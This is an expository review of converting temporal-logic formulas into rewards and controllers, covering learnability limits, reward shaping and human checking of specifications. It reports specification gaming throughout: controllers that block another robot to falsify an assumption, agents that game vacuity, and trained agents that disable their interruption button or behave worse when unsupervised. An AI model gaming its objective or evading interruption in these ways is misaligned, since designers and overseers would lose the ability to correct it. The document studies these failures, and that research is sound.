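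A low ζ can mislead an agent in practice, even when any ζ is correct in theory. In one test, an agent had to choose between two chains of states. One had many rewarded transitions but ended badly, while the other had no rewarded transitions until it ended well. After 20,000 practice runs with a low ζ, the agent's estimates for the two chains were so close that the program treated them as equally good, and the policy succeeded only half the time. With a high enough ζ, it succeeded every time.

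A high ζ is also a problem because it delays rewards. At 0.9999, the agent takes an average of 10,000 of these transitions before it receives a reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that late rewards require long practice runs. Its remedy gives rewards earlier and is equivalent to a biased form of discounting. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) confirms that the direct Rabin method fails, and points out that Rabin automata are now easy to translate into suitable Büchi automata.

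Alur and colleagues had left open whether average rewards could work for all of LTL if the designer built a new reward machine for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that they can. The machine needs memory and has to take the actual states and actions as input, not only their labels, but the designer doesn't need to know any transition probabilities.

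The paper uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once to show why memory is necessary. After its visit, the car drives around just like a car that never stopped. Without memory, both earn the same average reward, so the agent has no reason to visit the station. A machine that counts visits can give a reward of 1 per step after the first visit and no reward after a second.

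### What an agent can't learn from any fixed number of attempts

A correct reward helps only if the agent can learn to maximise it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples calculated in advance only if the formula can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "Brown at the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually yellow" and "never red" don't.

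Their explanation uses two environments. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, while one that always chooses the wrong action never will. Until the agent has seen a move to the goal or the dead end, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be right 90% of the time, it needs at least about 1.6/p samples, which is 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms with different values of p, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

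Learners that use discounted rewards can have such guarantees, but only because discounting changes the objective. Suppose p is one in a million, the discount factor is 0.99, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The right action is then worth about 0.0001, because the reward usually comes so late. The wrong action is worth 0, so it is nearly optimal for the discounted reward, even though it reduces the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that no conversion of these tasks to discounted rewards, even one that also modifies the environment, can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula.

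Learners that maximise average reward face this limit too, so it isn't specific to logic. The 2024 translation therefore guarantees only that the agent approaches the best policy as training continues indefinitely. The agent does this by solving a series of discounted problems.

Yang and colleagues list several ways around the limit. If someone knows the smallest transition probability in the environment, the learner can work out how many samples it needs. Another is to add a deadline. "Reach yellow within 100 steps without touching red" is learnable because the first 100 steps always determine whether a run satisfies it. But if the only safe route takes 120 steps, a run that the person would accept now fails the formula.

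### What recent methods repair

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to give the agent useful feedback earlier, because an agent early in training has almost nothing to learn from when the automaton rewards only task completion.

Adalat and Belardinelli give every proposition a value from 0 to 1 and reward the agent at every step according to how well the run satisfies the formula so far. When a cart has to balance a pole, for example, "balanced" is 1 if the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to 0.209 radians, or about 12 degrees. The value is the same whether the sensor reports radians or degrees, which solves the units problem. But the designer has to choose the limit of 0.209 and the weights of the two formulas for this task, which are 2 and 4.

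These graded rewards led to higher average task completion than true-or-false rewards in 11 of the 12 test environments. They beat the environments' hand-made rewards in only three, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. The hand-made rewards sometimes used information that the graded ones did not. In small gridworlds, grading by distance could also mislead the agent, because the straight-line direction to a goal may lead into a wall.

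Rewarding the agent at every step can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot must eventually get close to a goal in a task that lasts 100 steps. One policy reaches a value of 0.8 after ten steps and stays there, collecting 0.8 × 90 = 72. Another gets nothing for 40 steps and then reaches the goal exactly, collecting 1 × 60 = 60. Even without discounting, the agent learns to stop short of the goal.

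There is a way to add early feedback without this side effect. Adalat and Belardinelli cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and the agent receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. Over a run, all the intermediate scores cancel. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, the extra rewards always add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total extra, so the best policy is still the best, even if the scores are badly chosen. Bad scores only slow learning down.

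Olivieri and colleagues use a different technique, hindsight replay, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the place it did reach as if it had been the goal. This is possible because their formulas contain the goal's coordinates, which can be replaced with those of the place the agent reached. A neural network can then apply what it has learned to the real goal. They found that the technique needed careful tailoring to work on complex goals.

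In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write the reward machine by hand and use short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. This avoids the large automata that automatic translation can produce, which they say make the original task hard to recognise. A formula can also detect that an agent is stuck and end the attempt. They keep the formulas short because the robustness of a long one often isn't known until the attempt is over. If a task needs several machines, the total reward is a weighted sum whose weights the designer has to choose.

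Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, extend reward machines so that they can count and remember values. A task can then require a robot to go north by any distance and return south by the same distance. They argue that describing tasks more precisely reduces misspecification. It can do so if the designer had to leave something out when using the older language, but it doesn't make the conversion to rewards more accurate. Their prototype also runs more slowly, and the machine may have infinitely many states.

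### Which of these errors are avoidable?

A formula and a reward are both mathematical objects, unlike a person's intent, so mathematicians can prove whether maximising one maximises the other. The proofs by Hahn and colleagues and in the 2024 translation show that every LTL formula can be converted to a reward without losing its best policy. An agent need not gamble because of a discount factor, chase frequent visits, or leave one good cell for another. Designers can also avoid the units problem by using automata instead of robustness, and can safely add early feedback through reward shaping. So when an error moves from a hand-made reward into the conversion, designers can still remove it.

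Without a deadline or some knowledge of the environment, designers can't be sure the agent has trained for long enough. Optimising the formula correctly also means late rewards and slow learning, which is why many practical systems still use robustness scores, discounting or hand-set weights.

Errors in the conversion are also easier to catch than errors in the propositions or grammar because, as Alur and colleagues point out, engineers can check independently whether the trained policy satisfies the original formula. Hahn and colleagues did this for 21 small environments, using a program that was given the exact transition probabilities. Without those probabilities, an engineer can run the agent and count violations. If a robot takes a route with a 10% risk of lava, 100 test runs will almost certainly reveal it, but a one-in-a-million risk would probably go unnoticed. The test uses the same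 detectors and formula as the training, so it can't reveal a mistake in either, or show that the agent satisfied the formula in a way that defeats its purpose.

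## Can an agent satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose?

An agent can follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) gives the example of a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for hitting targets. The designers assumed the agent would also try to finish the race, but the reward didn't depend on finishing.

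Some researchers cite specification gaming as a reason to state a robot's mission as a temporal logic formula, as in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022). But a formula helps with the boat only if its writer remembers to include the finish line. A boat that circles the same few targets forever satisfies G F target ("keep hitting targets"). Hahn and colleagues suggest using a formula to require the boat to finish, and rewards only to choose among ways of finishing.

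### Vacuous satisfaction

Many formulas contain an "if … then", which is false in only one case:

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

When A is false, the statement holds whatever happens to B. Vacuous satisfaction means satisfying "if A then B" by never letting A happen.

Satisfying a rule vacuously is often harmless, as when a charging robot satisfies the drying rule by never entering the water. But an office robot with the rule G(request ⇒ F coffee), "whenever someone asks for coffee, bring it", could park in a locked storeroom where it never receives a request. It would then satisfy the rule without bringing anyone coffee. The cases differ in whether the person would be happy for the triggering event never to happen, and the formula doesn't record that.

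### Winning by breaking an assumption

In reactive synthesis, software builds a controller directly from a formula. The controller can't dictate what people or other machines do, so the formula usually has the form

assumptions ⇒ goals.

The software treats the task as a game and looks for a controller that makes the formula true however the environment behaves. Because the formula is an "if … then" statement, the controller also wins if the assumptions are false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

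*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that a synthesis program called slugs produces controllers like this coach. The paper's smallest maze has three columns and two rows, with walls that allow a robot to change rows only in the middle column. The robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot shares the maze, and the formula assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. Without that assumption, the second robot could stop in the middle column forever and make the task impossible.

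A sensible controller waits for the second robot to pass and then goes through. The controller from slugs waits until the second robot has moved to the upper row, then drives its own robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the controller counts as correct, although its own robot never reaches the upper left. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the controller parks its robot in the middle column instead. Slugs returned a blocking controller for all five maze sizes.

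A controller may also stop doing its job after the environment breaks an assumption, even if the controller did nothing to cause this. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the formula is true whatever the controller does next, so a formally correct controller could stop serving planes altogether.

### What the remedies cost

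Slugs already uses a stricter version of "if … then", which lets a controller break a safety requirement (one that a finite run can violate) only after the environment has broken a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues show what this prevents, using a system that must answer each request at the next step. The formula assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats one before getting an answer. Under the ordinary "if … then", the controller can satisfy the formula by never answering, because the environment must then either stop sending requests or repeat one too early, and either breaks the assumption.

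The strict version rules this out because the controller would break its own requirement first. But if the controller only has to answer eventually, it doesn't violate the requirement at any particular moment, so it can again win by never answering. The maze task also consists of goals to reach repeatedly, with no deadline, so the strict version didn't help there.

The strict version also leaves some specifications with no controller. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives an example in which the excluded controller would have won by breaking its own requirement in order to force the environment into a violation. Reporting that no controller exists is arguably better than producing that one.

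*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) proposes allowing only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. It gives a method for calculating such assumptions when a specification can't be met without them. Choosing a good assumption is difficult. In the paper's example, a hardware system must eventually grant every request, but must not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal. If the signal never stops, the system can't meet both requirements. Assuming that the signal is never sent makes the specification achievable, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. A better assumption is that the signal eventually pauses after each request, though even weaker assumptions also work.

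There isn't always a single weakest assumption, and no known method finds the smallest set of long-run assumptions quickly in every case. Chatterjee and colleagues settle for a set from which no assumption can be removed. Their rule would also exclude the assumption in the maze, because the first robot can always block a corner. The designer would then have to find a replacement.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require the controller to ensure that, at every point in a run, the environment can still satisfy its long-run assumptions. In the maze, the resulting controller lets the second robot pass. The table compares the two methods.

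| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard controller | Controller that never blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Much of the extra size comes from actually doing the task, since parking in a corner takes few states. In another test, the second robot could move faster and jump over the first, so the first could not block it. With this change, the standard method produced 3,926 states in 37 seconds for the 3 × 20 maze, and the new method produced 6,000 in 163 seconds.

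The new condition guarantees only that the second robot has some way to reach its corners, and the robot may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a second robot that has to return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right. Their controller would block it at that point. For some tasks, no controller meets the new condition.

Engineers can also test for the problem before they use a controller, by replacing the goals with an impossible one and running the synthesis again. If some controller still wins, it must win by breaking the assumptions. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) examined 79 specifications and found this weakness to be "a common problem". The tools for *Spectra* (2019), a specification language, can show how a controller could break the assumptions and highlight a minimal set of assumptions responsible.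 *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert) describes how to build controllers that don't exploit the weakness, along with faster ways to detect it.

A specification with this weakness may still yield a good controller, so checking the controller is also worthwhile. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) build controllers that choose a robot's next action whenever the last one succeeds or fails. Their test tasks include a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. They tried several ways of writing the rules about retrying failed actions. Combining a fairness assumption about outcomes with a memory of unfinished actions could produce controllers that were formally correct but entered loops from which they could never reach the goal. Their software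 now searches each controller for such loops and won't turn it into robot code if it finds one.

### An audit of trained agents

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examined whether agents trained by reinforcement learning use each part of the formula they satisfy. The main example is a version of FrozenLake, the grid of ice and holes, with the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act ⇒ F reset).

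The agent has to reach the goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it then has to visit a reset square. One eight-move route goes through both squares, and another avoids the activation square. Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To tell such routes apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into "never step on the activation square". A run that still satisfies the formula didn't need the reset. The vacuity of a policy is then

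V = 1 − Pr(the run needs the reset | the run satisfies the original formula).

V is 0 if every successful run needs the reset and 1 if none does. The audit compares V with two baselines. One is the lowest value any successful policy could have, which is 0 on this map. The other is the average for other trained policies with nearly the same task reward and probability of satisfying the formula.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a reward only for satisfying the formula, and the formula reward with shaping, which gives earlier feedback without changing which policies are best.

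| Reward | V compared with similar policies | 95% interval | Policies that avoid the activation square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Formula reward | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Formula reward with shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column follows from the averages because nothing on this map is random, so each policy has a V of 0 or 1. One agent with the task reward is missing because it never satisfied the formula. The formula reward is the same for both routes, so the difference must come from how the agents learn. The agents trained directly on the formula were the least likely to enter the situation its last clause covers.

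The audit covers nine other tasks, and most showed something different.

| Task | Clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | after a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance point | every agent avoided the warning |
| Office with decorations | never touch a decoration | every agent took a route around them that cost nothing |
| Office with coffee and mail | collect them in either order | each order went unused in about half the policies, whatever the reward |
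| Water tank | after switching mode, stay in it for a while | agents with formula rewards used the clause; the best policy for the task reward sacrificed satisfaction |
| Coloured grids (two) | recover from danger near bombs or an enemy | only shaping worked, in 28 of 28 and 11 of 11 runs; the other rewards never did |
| Absent supervisor | avoid punishable behaviour even when unsupervised | shaping gave 100% satisfaction; the other rewards gave 50% |
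| Safe interruptibility | never press the button that disables interruption | with the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed it; with formula rewards, none did |
| Whisky and gold | never take the whisky, which makes later actions unreliable | with the task reward, 27 of 50 agents always complied; with formula rewards, all did |

The coloured grids count as two tasks but test similar clauses. In the absent supervisor task, the failures came from learning, not the formula, because training with shaping produced a policy that always satisfied the formula. More training also fixed the failures in the whisky task.

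Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it earns the maximum reward under both. The retrained agent may therefore behave differently only because it learned another of several equally good policies. In 173 published task specifications, only 631 of 4,526 formula parts passed a basic screening for this kind of experiment.

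A better experiment used two incompatible formulas, one requiring the activation square and one forbidding it. In 50 runs with each formula, the agents always learned to follow the one they were trained on. Formulas can therefore influence training, even though the usual test often can't prove that a particular clause did.

The environments are small enough for exact calculation, and the reward clearly affected vacuity among equally successful policies only in FrozenLake. The audit therefore shows that policies with equal scores can behave differently, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

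### What a vacuity check can catch

Supporters of formulas can point out that vacuity has a formal definition, so a program can test for it. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* describes a test that needs only the specification, so it can be run before any controller exists. Many exploits of reward functions have no comparable test. For example, a boat's total score doesn't show whether the designer wanted it to finish the race.

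Designers can also build a check into training. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write specifications for programs and gives zero reward for trivial ones, such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Otherwise a model could earn more from a trivial specification that passes verification than from a serious attempt that fails.

But vacuity and gaming are different. By Bacchiani's measure, a robot that stays dry has a V of 1 for the drying rule, while one that drives into the water and then dries off has a V of 0. Bacchiani recommends choosing the policy that uses the clause, or retraining towards it, which would be bad advice here because that policy drives into the water. The audit's other recommendation, to add tests that force the triggering situation, makes more sense. An engineer could place the dry robot in water and see whether it dries off before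 charging.

A check for vacuity can also miss gaming. Suppose the formula for an office robot is "eventually clean up a mess", and the office is already clean. The robot can satisfy the formula by spilling coffee and wiping it up. This passes the check because the robot would not satisfy the formula without the clean-up.

### How many cases are there?

Errors in other steps can also lead to gaming. Hahn and colleagues give another example in which discounting encourages a gamble. A robot has to patrol four rooms forever, but an electrical wire hangs across the shortest route, and trying to fix it carries a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot. An agent trained to prioritize endless patrolling over the discounted reward took the longer route.

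The next table adds the car that reversed through a junction and the robot that dug for gold, two trained agents from Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments with unreliable detectors.

| Case | Behaviour | Where the error came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | blocks the other robot | an assumption in the formula | software produced the controller |
| Robot supervisor | enters a loop away from the goal | the retry rules in the formula | software produced the controller |
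| Car at a junction | reverses through red lights | a guess about what the detector couldn't see | agent learned it in simulation |
| Gold digger | keeps digging in the same place | repeated reports treated as independent | agent learned it in simulation |
| Request system | never answers | an assumption in the formula | constructed example |
| Flight control | stops serving planes | an assumption in the formula | constructed example |
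| Patrol robot | risks the electrical wire | conversion to a discounted reward | constructed example |

This evidence is limited. None of the seven cases comes from a robot doing real work, and three are constructed examples. Maoz and Ringert's 79 specifications show that controllers often have the opportunity to break assumptions, but not how often they do so. None of the cases involves a formula learned from demonstrations, so there is little direct evidence about gaming in the systems that specification inference produces.

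### Is the loophole smaller than in a reward?

If the designer forgets a requirement, a formula and a reward function can have the same loophole. The boat that circles its targets satisfies "keep hitting targets" and also collects a reward for each hit. A formula does remove the incentive to repeat a task for more reward, because its result is only true or false. An office robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up gains by making more messes, but the formula "eventually clean up a mess" gives it no reason to make more than one.

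As in the lava example, a requirement in the formula is harder to outweigh than a penalty. In the interruptibility task, agents trained on "never press the button" never pressed it, even though the ordinary task reward favoured pressing. But the comparison was uneven, because the task came from a set of environments built to expose known failures, and Bacchiani already knew about the button when writing the formula. Someone with the same knowledge could have added a large penalty to the reward. The result shows that a prohibition works once someone has written it down, but not that people who write formulas are more likely to think of it.

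Assumptions create a loophole that simple rewards don't have. If the robot in the maze received a reward for each visit to its two corners, parking in the lower left would earn it nothing, but parking there fully satisfies the formula. Avoiding a trigger works against both kinds of objective, since a robot that stays dry also avoids any penalty for charging while wet.

A formula leaves a smaller loophole than a reward when the main danger is that the agent will trade one requirement against another or repeat an easy success, but a larger one when the task depends on assumptions that the agent can break. Engineers can test for that extra loophole automatically, which is an advantage over rewards, but testing the formula alone can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

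## Can people see the errors in a formula they read?

The case for formulas rests on the assumption that readers who know what they want will notice when a requirement is missing. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested this in 2023 and 2024, using simple games with a clear rule for winning, so that every specification was objectively right or wrong. In the first test, people scored slightly lower on average than they would have by approving every specification. In the second, which had only two possible answers, they were right 65% of the time.

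### Judging a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people about a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each person saw a starting position and an STL specification, and had to say whether a team that obeyed the specification would always win. They could choose from three answers:

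- the specification is valid
- it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it
- it is invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose

The last answer describes excess permission. Everyone first completed a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5, plus 67 cents for each right answer.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would average 33%, but always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

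The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, a version with English in place of the symbols and each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people said afterwards that they preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main problem, because the English version had none.

Length probably isn't the main problem either. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and people made only slightly more errors on the longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Siu told MIT News (2023) that each set of rules was equivalent to at most a paragraph of text, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

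These results cast doubt on the 25 papers that claimed people can interpret temporal logic but did not test the claim on outside readers. Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to make learned formulas easier to interpret, a method for learning shorter decision trees, and it also lacked evidence that readers benefit.

### Why people approve too much

People gave more right answers than wrong ones when a specification was valid, but more wrong answers than right ones when it allowed a loss. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively.

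Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The charging robot's first formula was "never on red, and on yellow at some point". Someone who checks it this way imagines the robot driving over plain tiles to the charger, and approves. To find the error, the reader has to look for a bad run that the formula allows, such as plain, blue, yellow.

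If people approve most formulas they read, their approval is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all formulas are correct, and that a reader approves 70% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 54% of the formulas the reader approves are correct, compared with 50% of all formulas.

The same tendency appears in other data. Siu and colleagues reanalysed answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected from students and researchers who judged whether a single trace satisfied an LTL formula. These participants did better overall, perhaps because they knew LTL, had only two answers to choose from, and considered one trace instead of all possible ones. But in one round, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the trace violated the formula, though they did in every other case. Siu and colleagues also cite Vinter,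 who had earlier found a similar bias among computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language.

### Experts were confident either way

Thirteen of the 62 participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, since a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. More familiar participants tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and some of the experts did badly.

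The experts were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 people were a little more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. So when an expert is sure a specification is safe, a colleague can't use that confidence to decide whether to check it again. With only 13 experts, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference in their confidence.

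Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods mostly write specifications or prove things about them, and rarely check by hand whether a specification matches what someone intended. They suggest that experience finding ways around rules, which auditors have, may be more useful than experience writing them.

### Making readers draw examples

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making people explore what a specification allows. They recruited 55 people and used a simpler game, in which a robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of a red player. The red players don't move, and the formulas use only "always" and "eventually", with time limits.

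An invented specification for this game is "at some point in the first 30 steps, be at the goal, and throughout the first 20 steps, stay at least two squares from red". A reader has to notice that the second half stops applying after 20 steps, even though both halves sound right. A robot that takes 28 steps to reach the goal can satisfy this specification but pass next to a red player after step 20 and lose.

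Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only read them. The other two groups also had to draw example runs: three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

| Condition | People, without those who gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
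|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations puts the effect of drawing with feedback between a loss of about 6 percentage points and a gain of about 16. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic improvement but not a useful one. People spent about twice as long on the task without becoming reliable.

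The drawings are more informative than the scores. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, while others failed to satisfy whole parts of the specification. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs, or 21%.

Drawing a correct example did not always lead to a correct answer. People who answered correctly about a valid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it, but for invalid specifications, those who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so. This is partly because an invalid specification usually permits some winning runs as well as losing ones, so someone could draw three winning runs and then approve it. Someone else could correctly answer "invalid" after drawing a losing run that the specification forbids. The 66% for this group therefore probably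 includes some answers that were right for the wrong reason.

One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This person looked for the worst run the specification allows, instead of a typical one. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search this way, or testing people whose jobs already require it, such as lawyers and compliance officers. Software can also generate worst-case runs for readers to judge.

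### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The two studies' scores, 45% and 65%, can't be compared directly because the first study offered three answers and the second only two. Random guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. A standard correction for guessing reduces the scores to about 18% and 30%, but it assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly, and in the first study they leaned towards "valid".

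The second study also had no specifications that were impossible to satisfy. Its formulas were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and its game was different. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up, for example by spending less than a minute on each question, and four who had been asked to think aloud. These differences push the scores in different directions, and nobody has measured how much each one affects them.

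The studies also disagree about whether people tend to approve specifications. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of a specification's validity. This weakens the evidence for a general bias toward approval, but the design may have hidden one. In the two drawing groups, approving a specification took three examples and rejecting it took only one, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to reject. People in the reading group had no such reason, but the analysis included only 13 of them. It is safest to conclude that people are often wrong about specifications, and that in some settings most of their mistakes are approvals.

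### Tests that people passed

Other experiments make temporal logic look much easier to read. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system for finding video clips of a simulated car. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system turns their choices into a finite-trace LTL formula. One query is for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car.

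After about ten minutes of training, 40 members of the public matched such queries to videos or English descriptions. Each question had four options. About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the six questions, and participants as a group did better than chance on the other two.

These people, though, had to recognise what a query meant with the correct meaning on the screen, while readers who validate a specification have to think of the unwanted run themselves. In about 90% of the wrong answers, people either mixed up which car was behind which or misunderstood the condition on what happens between the start and the end, usually by ignoring it. The second mistake is still relevant to safety formulas, where "never on red" is a condition of that kind.

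*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with program code. The researchers translated programs written by two AI models into precise English and had experienced programmers examine about 400 bugs. For 82% to 83% of the bugs, the programmers judged that a reader could recognise the error from the English description. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough.

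The programmers already had the error messages and test cases, so this shows only that the bugs were visible, and an ordinary user might not notice them. Some errors are also easier to see in code than in a formula. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made its own choice, such as removing records that the user wanted to keep. A program has to do something with those records, so its description includes a line about removing them. A formula that doesn't mention water permits every way of dealing with water, so it contains no line about water that a reader could object to.

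Some researchers ask people for their opinion instead of testing them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated program specifications from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well each one captured the program's purpose. The ratings were favourable, but they can't replace a test of accuracy. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study rated the English format highest, although it didn't help them find errors.

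Language models can now explain a formula to its reader. Newcomb and Ochoa prompted their models to match the parts of each requirement to parts of the formula. They also discuss software that draws a formula as a timeline. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, and used the results to improve the prompt. A good explanation could correct a misreading of "until", but an accurate explanation of an incomplete formula will leave out whatever the formula leaves out.

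### How far do these results apply?

Both Lincoln Laboratory studies used artificial games, and their participants had no stake in the result beyond a few dollars. An engineer who knows a warehouse well might remember an accident that a formula fails to prevent. But the games were easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers told everyone exactly what counted as winning. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't check a formula against such a simple intention, they are likely to do worse with a complicated one. That is plausible, but it ignores how knowing the subject helps people. Familiar subject matter can also mislead them. Vinter found that when a specification referred to real things, even trained readers fell back on everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic.

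Most of the participants were novices. In the second study, only seven people rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. Each study lasted a single session, and in Vinter's research, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A professional who checked specifications every week might do far better than anyone in these experiments. But supporters of formulas often have ordinary users in mind, such as someone reprogramming a robot at home, and novices are the right people to study for that use.

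The question was also stricter than practice sometimes requires. A specification counted as invalid if any run it permitted lost, even if a planner would never choose that run. Approving a specification whose only flaw is such runs does no harm until someone changes the map or the planner's costs.

These objections don't show that formulas are easy to check just because their meaning is exact. Siu thinks researchers have confused having an exact meaning with being easy to check, and told MIT News that the two "are not the same thing". Siu would keep formal specifications, and recommends more work on how to present them and how people use them. Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they have to choose between them and can't simply approve one.

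### Are reward functions any easier to read?

Neither study had a group that read a reward function for the same game, so neither shows that formulas are harder to check than reward functions. The available evidence suggests that people find reward functions hard to check too.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty at random, can't eat while it is thirsty, and should spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. The reward function consists of just four numbers. One participant chose these:

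| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and the rewards follow that order. But the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty. If it leaves to find food, it may get thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step.

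Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a function that failed to express the task in at least some layouts, even though they could train agents and watch the results. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. At some point, 83% of participants had judged each state separately by how good it is to be there, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A reader who approves a formula after imagining one good run makes a similar mistake. Both check something that looks sensible without working out what an optimising agent would do.

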